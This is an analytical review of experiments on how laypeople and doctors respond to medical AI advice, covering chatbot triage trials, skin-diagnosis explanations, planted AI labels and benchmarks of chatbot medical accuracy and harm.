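In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, a 2025 trial, people decided how urgently a patient needed care. Those who used the symptom-checking app Ada followed correct advice in 37% of cases (63 of 170) and resisted wrong advice in 72% (21 of 29), though the second figure is imprecise because the sample is so small. They ignored correct advice more often than they followed it, which is the opposite of overtrust.

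### The *Nature Medicine* trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) reports the largest of these experiments. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific between August and October 2024. It randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

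Each participant worked through up to two of ten scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. The conditions ranged from a common cold and hay fever to a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). The scenarios addressed the reader as "you" and included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

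Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the first three doctors' answers, listed the relevant conditions.

Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

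| Share of responses | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but participants using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did significantly better than those participants, with odds of naming a relevant condition 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which suggests a success rate in the mid-to-high 40s in percentage terms. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports a rate of more than 40%. The abstract describes chatbot users as "no better than the control group", which understates how much worse they did at naming relevant conditions.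 The control group was also better at naming the most serious possibilities.

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they identified the level of care needed. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% expected from guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The gap between 95% and 34.5% probably exaggerates how much accuracy was lost when people used the models. A response counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong answers, so a model that lists five possibilities has a better chance than a person who writes down one. Participants named 1.33 conditions on average. The level of care is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one option. The models alone averaged 56.3% on that question, and participants using them scored below 44.2%. Even someone who copied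 Llama 3's choice would have been wrong about half the time, so the chatbots could help less on this question than the 95% figure implies.

### Where the exchange broke down

The middle row of the table shows that problems arose at two steps. When participants described the problem, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the time. Participants then left roughly half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers.

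The first loss occurred partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model. Several people mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answers could be.

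The models also made mistakes. Two of them focused on a single term in the participant's message that was not central to the case (in one conversation, "Saudi Arabia"). Another recommended that a participant in Britain call both an incomplete American phone number and Australia's emergency number. In two conversations, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details.

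In the most alarming example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as a sign that models are inconsistent. Lumley (2026), a biostatistician at the University of Auckland, noticed that the second person hadn't mentioned how the headache began. A sudden onset is one of the main warning signs of this kind of bleeding, but a layperson can't be expected to know that. Lumley points out that learning what to ask is an important part of a doctor's training.

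*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) develops this argument. Most tests of medical AI start with a well-described case, but patients first have to turn a vague experience into a description, and doctors normally help them do this by taking a history. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. It also suggests that part of the failure may depend on how researchers frame the task, which they could test by changing the instructions slightly.

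The second loss is more relevant to the question of trust. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Two participants explained their decisions as if the chatbot were a person, and one of them said "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, including one who seems to have withheld some information to test the chatbot's suggestions and some who steered the conversation away from its mistakes.

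The trial doesn't show how often people rejected good advice because they distrusted it. Participants gave no answer before using the chatbot, so a person who ignored a correct suggestion may have disbelieved it, overlooked it or preferred another of the chatbot's suggestions.

The three models are also more than two years old, but one of the researchers said in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions in triage suggest the same problems remain. A chatbot that asked better questions might avoid much of the first loss. The second might persist even with a much more knowledgeable model if it still left people to choose among several possibilities. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results in a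 given scenario did not predict how well real people had done in it, so developers can't easily settle the matter without human volunteers.

### The skin-diagnosis study

In the second experiment, the AI analysed the same photographs that participants saw, so they didn't have to describe anything to it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a preprint by researchers at MIT, Columbia and elsewhere, reports how 623 laypeople decided whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. MIT's press release, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), calls it a "new MIT study" in which non-experts trusted AI advice "even when it was incorrect". That wording is very close to the headlines about Shekar and colleagues' study, but the two studies are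 separate, and this one has far better evidence for the phrase because each mole had a known diagnosis.

After a short lesson on recognising melanoma, each participant judged 12 photographs from a set split equally between melanoma and harmless moles and between lighter and darker skin. The researchers chose the photographs so that, for each participant, the AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Half the participants judged each photograph on their own and again after seeing the AI's answer. The other half saw the AI's answer from the start and judged again after it disappeared.

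The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of four ways of presenting the AI's answer:

- the answer with the AI's level of confidence
- a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the answer
- similar images with the same diagnosis
- a short written explanation by a language model, GPT-4V.

A separate image-recognition program made the diagnosis, and the researchers instructed GPT-4V to justify it, right or wrong, using only criteria it was "certain of". Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may have made the explanations sound more confident. A chatbot free to express doubt might mislead people less.

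| Change in laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Xu and colleagues write these changes with a percent sign, and Columbia DBMI quotes Xu giving them as "about 13%" and "about 21%". They are percentage points. Since the AI was right about ten photographs in 12, the two figures for written explanations should combine to give the overall gain, and they do:

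(10/12 × 13.4) − (2/12 × 21.1) = 7.65

Someone who starts at 70% accuracy and gains 13.4 percentage points reaches about 83%, while a 13.4 percent increase would bring them to only about 79%.

The written explanations misled people even though they rarely described features that weren't there. They often pointed to ambiguous features instead. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Participants had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign, so the explanation would have seemed to confirm the diagnosis.

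There is moderate evidence that written explanations have a stronger effect than a bare answer. Accuracy differed by 34.5 points between right and wrong advice when participants read an explanation, and by 23.2 points when they saw only the answer and confidence level. The difference between these gaps was significant (p = 0.03), but neither the extra benefit of explanations when the advice was right nor their extra harm when it was wrong was significant separately. Each person saw only two wrong answers, so the 21-point drop is based on a fairly small number of judgements.

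### How accurate the AI has to be

These figures make it possible to estimate when written explanations help on balance. If p is the share of cases the AI gets right, then:

average change in accuracy = 13.4 × p − 21.1 × (1 − p)

This is zero when p is 21.1 ÷ 34.5, or about 61%. Below that, people would do better without the AI. For the answer and confidence level alone, the break-even point is about 63%.

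| AI accuracy | Change with written explanation | Change with answer and confidence only |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.9 | −3.0 |
| 60% | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| 70% | +3.1 | +1.6 |
| 83% (as in the study) | +7.7 | +4.7 |
| 95% | +11.7 | +7.4 |

By this estimate, a written explanation helps people more than the answer alone whenever the AI is accurate enough to be worth using. Removing fluent explanations to protect people would therefore also reduce how often they reach the correct answer.

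However, the calculation assumes that people would react in the same way to a better or worse AI, though they might well learn to ignore one that kept making mistakes. It also counts all errors equally. Missing a melanoma can be fatal, while mistaking a harmless mole for melanoma usually means worry and an unnecessary appointment. Nearly all the improvement in the study came from fewer false alarms. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points for harmless moles and by 0.5 points for melanoma, and the increase for melanoma was not significant.

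### The clinicians in the same study

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, and the researchers concluded that physicians resist an AI's mistakes.

This conclusion needs some caution because the physicians were right only about one time in nine to begin with, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points, as the laypeople's did. The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. The AI was right in about 79% of their cases, but with its help their first answer was right in only about a third.

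Better evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task. More of them were "deferential", meaning that they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. The difference was about 7 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Physicians were also more often deferential, by 19 points, when they saw the AI's answer and a written explanation before forming their own opinion.

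Written explanations seemed to help physicians least, with a gain of 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the answer and confidence level alone. This order is the opposite of the one for laypeople, but the difference among physicians was not significant.

### Whether the two experiments conflict

Participants underused good advice in Bean and colleagues' experiment and relied too heavily on bad advice in Xu and colleagues'. The experiments' different formats explain part of this. In the skin study, the AI had the whole photograph and chose one of two answers, so its advice was easy to follow and usually right. In the Oxford trial, the chatbot had only what the participant typed and often offered several possibilities, most of them wrong. Someone inclined to trust the AI would have done well in the skin study, but in the Oxford trial would still have had to decide which suggestion to trust.

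The laypeople in the skin study were also less deferential than the 21-point drop suggests. They were right about 70% of the time on their own. If that rate held for all the photographs, then out of every 100 that the AI judged correctly, people were initially wrong on about 30, and the written explanation led them to correct about 13 of those. Out of every 100 that the AI got wrong, people were initially right on about 70, and the explanation led them to switch to a wrong answer on 21 of those.

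| When the AI contradicted the participant | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, urgency of care | 37% | 28% |
| Skin study, written explanation (estimate) | about 44% | about 30% |

The estimates for the skin study are rough. Photographs that an AI gets wrong are probably harder for people too, in which case people started with fewer right answers and gave up a larger share of them. The calculation also assumes that people rarely change their minds when the AI agrees with them. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) found this when 81 people diagnosed short written cases and then received an AI's opinion. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. No diagnosis counted as correct in that experiment, so it measures how much the AI influenced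 people, not whether they used its advice well.

In all three experiments, people kept their own answer more often than they changed it. They were only slightly more willing to switch when the AI was right. In the skin study, wrong advice lowered accuracy more than right advice raised it, largely because people's initial answers were more often right than wrong.

In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, participants became more confident when the AI agreed with them, but their confidence hardly changed when it contradicted them. A person who wrongly thinks a symptom is harmless may therefore feel surer after hearing the same from an AI, and put off seeing a doctor. Counting only changed answers would miss this increase in confidence.

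### Attempts to match trust to accuracy

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings work better than the short disclaimer most chatbots carry. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", or a series of cards describing particular risks with examples. Some cards covered general risks and others covered health risks, and some participants also read why language models make such errors. Everyone then looked at the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2.

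The cards reduced trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health reduced it more than general ones, while explaining the causes of errors made no significant difference. But participants' confidence about when to use AI did not differ significantly, averaging 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without.

Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether people made better decisions, and lower trust could lead to worse ones. A warning that applies to every answer doesn't help people pick out the bad ones. If it makes people take less advice overall, it would protect them from an inaccurate AI but deprive them of help from an accurate one. Encouragingly, participants who knew more about AI felt more confident about when to use it after reading the cards. This suggests that warnings may be more useful to people who can already make sense of them.

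Stating uncertainty about a particular answer is more promising in principle, because the AI can sound less sure when it is more likely to be wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and similar reviews describe several experiments of this kind, including one on medical searches that paired wrong answers with expressions of doubt. According to Zhou and colleagues, earlier research found that communicating uncertainty, removing direct answers, or making people think before they accept a suggestion can reduce overreliance, though the effects vary with the task and the person. In the skin study, however, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level still lost 14.6 points when the AI was wrong.

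Xu and colleagues suggest showing laypeople similar images instead of a written explanation, because comparing images takes more active thought. Their results give limited support to this idea. Similar images did less harm than written explanations when the AI was wrong, but they also did less good when it was right. With either format, the AI had to be right about 61% of the time for the good to offset the harm. The four formats tested mainly changed how much the AI influenced laypeople, and none made them much better at telling right advice from wrong.

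The researchers also recommend that people form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The share of laypeople who were deferential was about 8 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's opinion first, but the difference was not significant, and the order did not affect final accuracy. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compared a lifelike AI voice that breathed and hesitated with a flat, mechanical one. Participants noticed the difference but were no more or less likely to follow the advice. However, the experiment had 81 participants, most of them from the researchers' own networks, and could have missed a modest effect.

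The clearest improvement in decisions came from Ada, an app that asks users a series of questions, as a doctor would when taking a history. In the trial of Ada and ChatGPT, people using Ada went from 53.2% to 64.5% accuracy in judging how urgently someone needed care, while those using ChatGPT stayed at about 54%. Ada may have done better because its users don't have to know in advance which symptoms matter, though the two tools differ in many other ways. Most of Ada's benefit came from cases that people could safely manage at home. Participants recognised 13.1% of these before using Ada and 36.9% afterwards, while with ChatGPT the figure fell from 16.3% to 8.1%.

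## Whether doctors catch wrong AI advice

Shekar and colleagues recommended that, at the minimum, a physician remain "within the loop" to filter out inaccurate information and inappropriate advice. This only works if doctors notice the errors, which the MIT team did not test. In most experiments that have tested this, wrong advice made doctors noticeably less accurate, sometimes by about as much as it did laypeople. Doctors also make good use of correct advice, so there is a stronger case for having them work with AI than for relying on them to catch its mistakes.

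The recommendation is close to existing policy. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, advised holding physicians responsible for any harm from their use of AI. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, points out that the same policy acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how an AI reached its recommendation. The European Union's AI Act also calls for people to check what AI produces in high-risk areas such as healthcare.

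### Patients with a meaningless label

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians would override an AI when their own patients' results contradicted it. In two experiments, 223 people who said they were doctors imagined treating a rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still in development. The researchers had invented both the disease and the drug, so no participant could already know about them.

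Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug had been for each group, from 0 (completely ineffective) to 100 (completely effective).

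Patients' recovery rates, with or without the drug, did not depend on how the AI classified them. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The researchers took the difference, 50, as the correct rating. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered in both cases, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Effect size (d) |
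|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: given the drug | 89.3% | 55.7% | 0.91 |
| First experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 0.70 |
| Second experiment: given the drug | 78.3% | 36.8% | 0.95 |
| Second experiment: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0.69 |

The effect size is the average gap divided by the standard deviation of that gap across physicians. Researchers often call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. All four gaps were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

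In the first experiment, the label led physicians to withhold a useful drug from some patients. The average physician gave it to about ten fewer of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients than of the 30 "highly sensitive" ones. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries. In the second experiment, physicians thought a useless drug worked fairly well, even for patients the AI had classified as unlikely to respond.

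Physicians' own results may have seemed to confirm the label. In the first experiment, a physician who followed the average pattern would have seen about 19 of 27 treated "highly sensitive" patients recover, and about 12 of 17 treated "lowly sensitive" patients. The recovery rate is the same, but anyone who counted recoveries would think the drug worked better in the first group. Consistent with this, physicians who gave the drug to more "lowly sensitive" patients also rated it more effective for them (a correlation of 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second), though the design can't prove that one caused the other.

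After seeing all 60 patients, physicians in the first experiment rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Those who rated it higher did not follow the labels significantly more. This is another sign that how much doctors say they trust an AI can be a poor guide to how much they follow it.

### How much the experiments say about doctors

These results don't necessarily show that the doctors were gullible. Recoveries in 27 and 17 patients are too few to rule out a real difference of 20 percentage points between the groups. The instructions didn't say whether anyone had tested the AI, and a physician who assumed somebody had could reasonably have kept some faith in it. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate bias from sensible reliance on the only guidance available, and that medical training encourages doctors to follow established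 classification systems.

The very high ratings in the second experiment are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered, so some physicians may have reported that figure instead of comparing it with recovery without the drug. But this would not explain why they rated the drug about 20 points higher for one group than for the other, so that gap is better evidence that the AI misled them than the high ratings are.

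The task also differs from the one the MIT team had in mind. A doctor checks a written answer against their medical knowledge. In these experiments, the mistake was visible only as a pattern over dozens of patients. The results are more relevant to whether doctors would notice a faulty system already in use at their hospital than to whether they would spot a wrong written answer.

### Consultation advice from an AI or a specialist

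Hospital doctors who are unsure about a case often ask a specialist for advice, and an AI could take the specialist's place. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), a news item on Bioengineer.org, describes a randomised study of this with internal medicine faculty, who are doctors at teaching institutions. They rated the AI's advice as highly as a human specialist's, and adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a human.

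It is unclear from the item's summary whether any of the advice was wrong, which matters a great deal for the MIT recommendation. If all of it was sound, the doctors were right to ignore the label. If some of it was wrong, equal rates could mean that they caught the errors from both sources or missed them from both. The study therefore suggests that these doctors were not prejudiced against AI, unlike the MIT team's own physicians, who may have been, but it is not evidence that doctors can tell good AI advice from bad.

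An experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* gave physicians some inaccurate advice. In a post about it, *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers wrote that physicians "were not able to effectively filter" this advice. They noted that designers can change how an AI presents its advice, for example by communicating its uncertainty, while nobody can regulate the advice doctors give one another.

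### Why physicians in the skin-diagnosis study held steady

The physicians' accuracy in the skin-diagnosis study barely changed when the AI was wrong, and Columbia DBMI described their expertise as a "firewall". These physicians seem to be the exception, since several other experiments with doctors had a different result.

The closest comparison is *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study in which 50 general practitioners (GPs) judged skin lesions before and after seeing advice that supposedly came from an AI.

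*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes two more studies. In Lahore, Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians six written cases and an AI to consult. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the AI's suggestions. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies associated with the muscle-weakening disorder myasthenia gravis. The AI instead suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited a test result the physicians had never received. In the other study, led by Sarah Jabbour, 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure with the help of an AI that was sometimes systematically biased.

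*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a test in which an AI suggested diagnoses while the physician was talking to the patient.

| Who took part | Task | Effect of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GPs | Skin lesions | 24 points fewer correct diagnoses |
| 44 physicians in Lahore | Written cases, half with errors | Score of 73.3%, against 84.9% with accurate advice |
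| 457 American clinicians | Acute respiratory failure | 11.3 points less accurate |
| Physicians in simulated consultations | Primary care | 16.5 points more likely to give the AI's wrong diagnosis (not significant) |
| 153 physicians in the skin-diagnosis study | Naming a skin disease | Almost no change |

The Lahore figures probably understate the harm from wrong advice, because only three of the six cases contained errors. If the physicians did equally well on the other three, their scores on the flawed cases were about 23 points lower. That is close to the GPs' loss of 24 points and to the 21 points laypeople lost in the skin-diagnosis study when a wrong answer came with a written explanation.

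The most likely reason for the exception is that those physicians were so rarely right on their own that their accuracy could not fall much. The GPs had an easier task and were right in 73.6% of everyday cases before seeing any advice. Their confidence also rose by 5.7 points after wrong advice, so they were unlikely to seek a second opinion.

In simulated consultations where the AI displayed a wrong suggestion, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 (57%). The researchers also ran the AI in the background of consultations where physicians couldn't see it, and physicians still made the same mistake as the AI in 19 of 47 (40%). Much of the agreement came from cases that misled both the physician and the AI, so the 57% figure alone overstates how much physicians relied on the AI.

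### Expertise, presentation, time and identity

Expertise in the particular task may help doctors catch wrong AI advice, but the evidence is mixed. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* compared ear specialists at different stages of their careers. When the AI's diagnosis differed from their first one, professors accepted it 66% of the time, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior ones. When professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final diagnosis was right in 11 of 26 cases, compared with 14 of 30 for senior residents. These samples are too small to show which group was better at choosing when to overrule the AI.

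Showing physicians the AI's answer before they have formed an opinion may also be a problem. Vinas and colleagues did this, and the physicians in the skin-diagnosis study deferred to the AI more when its answer came first. But the GPs gave their own answer first and still lost 24 points, so changing the order would not be enough. Explanations don't seem to solve the problem either. Jabbour's team showed clinicians which areas of the chest X-ray the AI had used, but according to Bihorac this did little to restore their accuracy.

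There is less evidence about the effect of time pressure. Wrong advice seems to have affected both the physicians in the simulated consultations, who had to think while talking to a patient, and those in Lahore, who worked from written cases. A doctor who has to approve dozens of AI drafts between appointments would probably check each one less carefully than a study participant, but these experiments don't show how much difference that makes.

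Vinas and colleagues recruited their physicians through Prolific, the same website that the MIT team used, and relied on what people said about their jobs. Their results closely resemble those of an earlier experiment they had run with ordinary internet users. This could mean that doctors are as easily misled as everyone else, or that some of the participants weren't doctors, though it would take many impostors to produce gaps this large. The Lahore physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers, so Qazi's team presumably knew who they were. Flawed advice still affected them. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

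### The case for keeping a doctor involved

These experiments don't show that patients would be better off without a doctor, because most of them prevented doctors from examining the patient, reading the medical record or asking questions. Doctors also seem much better than laypeople at using correct advice.

The ear study gives the best evidence on whether doctors catch wrong AI advice. With the AI's help, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses and changed 46 right ones to wrong. In 33 of those 46, the AI had given the same correct diagnosis as the clinician's first one, so bad advice was not the cause. The published counts also allow an estimate of how well clinicians told good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer at least 84% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and they kept their own answer about 70% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

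| When the AI contradicted the person | Took correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople using Ada | 37% | 72% |
| Laypeople in the skin-diagnosis study (estimate) | about 44% | about 70% |
| Clinicians in the ear study (estimate) | at least 84% | about 70% |

The tasks are very different, and the last figure is based on fewer than 50 cases. But the comparison suggests that the clinicians' advantage was in recognising when the AI was right. They were no better than laypeople at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong.

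A randomised trial also supports having doctors work with chatbots. Physicians with access to a chatbot spent more time on cases and made safer decisions than those without, according to *Better Together* (Mitchell, 2025), a press release from the Boston hospital whose researchers took part in the trial. The extra time may partly explain the safer decisions, so a clinic that introduced AI to get through more patients might lose some of the benefit.

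Whether working with an AI helps depends heavily on how often the AI is right. Vinas and colleagues note that the studies in which people and AI did better together have usually used AIs with low error rates. For the GPs, correct advice raised accuracy by 13.2 points on everyday cases and 16.5 points on another set. Given the 24-point loss from wrong advice, the AI would have to be right about 60 to 65% of the time to help on balance, by the same calculation used earlier for laypeople. The AI in the simulated consultations was right in only 64% of them.

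An improvement in average accuracy doesn't show that doctors can act as the filter Shekar and colleagues recommended. A doctor and an AI can do better together than either alone even if the doctor misses many of the AI's mistakes. The MIT team seems to have been aware of this problem, since it warned that supervising doctors could be biased towards or against an AI's output. A direct test of the recommendation would give doctors AI-written replies to patients, plant errors in some, and count how many errors the doctors corrected before sending the replies.

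## How accurate chatbots' medical answers are now

Whether people overtrust a chatbot depends on how accurate it is. The MIT participants' average trust rating of about 4 out of 5 may have been too high for GPT-3, but it would be about right for a model whose answers were almost always sound. The best models of 2026 are much closer to that standard than GPT-3 was, and they have outscored doctors in several tests. They still give potentially unsafe answers, and estimates of how often range from a few percent of the time to almost half.

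Better accuracy solves only part of the problem. *But it sounded confident*, a study of how people use chatbots' medical advice, describes the ideal user as confident enough to consider a suggestion but critical enough to check one that may be wrong. Someone who gives every answer a trust rating of 4 may trust a good model by the right amount on average but still trust its worst answers far too much.

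### Questions that invite misinformation

Several news outlets reported in April 2026 that half of chatbots' medical answers are problematic. The figure comes from a study in *BMJ Open* by Nicholas Tiller and colleagues, who put 50 questions to each of five free chatbots in February 2025. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*, lists the versions as Gemini 2.0, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, ChatGPT 3.5 and Grok 2, all of which are now several generations old.

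Experts rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, a problematic answer was one that could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or harm if they followed it without professional guidance. The researchers also looked for false balance, where an answer gives unscientific claims the same weight as scientific ones.

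They chose five subjects where misinformation is common (cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance) and wrote questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. One question assumed that raw milk has health benefits and asked how much to drink to get them, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study*. Another asked whether women will ever beat men in an elite marathon, which is hardly a medical question. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where the scientific consensus is probably easiest to find.

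Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A list of the best supplements, for example, gives a chatbot many chances to include something doubtful. Tiller's team acknowledged that its approach may have overstated how common problematic answers are, since most people don't try to make a chatbot give bad answers.

BMJ Group's release seems to say that 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic. Fox (2026), in *New study*, reports that 58% of Grok's answers were problematic to some degree, compared with 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. Fox's version is more likely to be right because it fits the overall average of about 50%.

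### False claims planted in the text

A study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026, tested whether models pass on a false claim in the text they receive. AARC's *Don’t Believe Everything Medical AI Tells You* (2026) describes the three kinds of text: real hospital discharge notes with a fabricated recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short clinical scenarios written by physicians.

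The models accepted the false claims about 32% of the time overall. The rate was 47% for the altered discharge notes, according to HealthLeaders' *Mount Sinai study reveals AI’s 47% error rate with fake docs' notes* (2026), and lower for social media text. Larger models were generally less likely to accept the false claims, although *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* notes exceptions.

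Reports differ on the size of the test. Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives 20 models and more than three million queries, while Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives nine models and more than a million queries. According to *AI Models Believe Medical Misinformation on Social Media*, the models came from families such as ChatGPT, Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Mistral. Gemma and Phi are small models that few patients are likely to use.

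Every text contained a falsehood, so the 32% is not an error rate for health questions. It is relevant to someone who pastes in a hospital letter containing a mistake, or who asks how to use a remedy that doesn't work. They may take the chatbot's reply as independent confirmation when it only repeats what they entered.

### The 29 case vignettes

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models during 2025 on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4. In each case, the model first listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms (a differential diagnosis), then chose tests, named the final diagnosis and planned treatment.

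The study, in *JAMA Network Open*, produced two figures that seem to contradict each other. Models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions, yet their average accuracy over all questions was between 81% and 90%. Differential diagnosis was the hardest step, but most of the gap comes from the scoring. Accuracy included partial credit, while a model failed a question unless it chose every correct option and no wrong ones. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, with independent mistakes. The chance of getting all ten right is:

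0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

The model would be 85% accurate and still fail 80% of such questions. A list of possible conditions with one missing is often still useful to a patient, unless the missing condition is an emergency.

The team's main score is also easy to misread. The team plots accuracy on the five types of question as a five-sided shape, and the score is that shape's area divided by the area for a perfect model. A model equally accurate on all five types would score the square of its accuracy, so Grok 4's 0.78, the highest score, corresponds to about 88% accuracy.

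Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Rao and colleagues tested the models without web search or optional reasoning settings, so they may do better in ordinary use. But the cases are publicly available, and some models may have been trained on them.

### Severe harm in 100 clinical cases

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured potential harm directly in *First, do NOHARM*. They released the study in December 2025 and have since updated it with tests from April to June 2026. Its 100 cases are based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford.

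For each case, three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated a list of possible actions from 1 to 9. The lists contained 4,249 actions in all, or about 42 per case. Leaving out a needed action (rated 7 or higher) was an error of omission, and recommending a harmful one (rated 3 or lower) was an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians considered it severe.

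AI answers could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest rates. Among general models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 8.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick had the highest, at almost one case in four (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026, *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*). Doing nothing for the patient could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

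In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving her drugs to prevent another reaction, then infusing the next dose more slowly.

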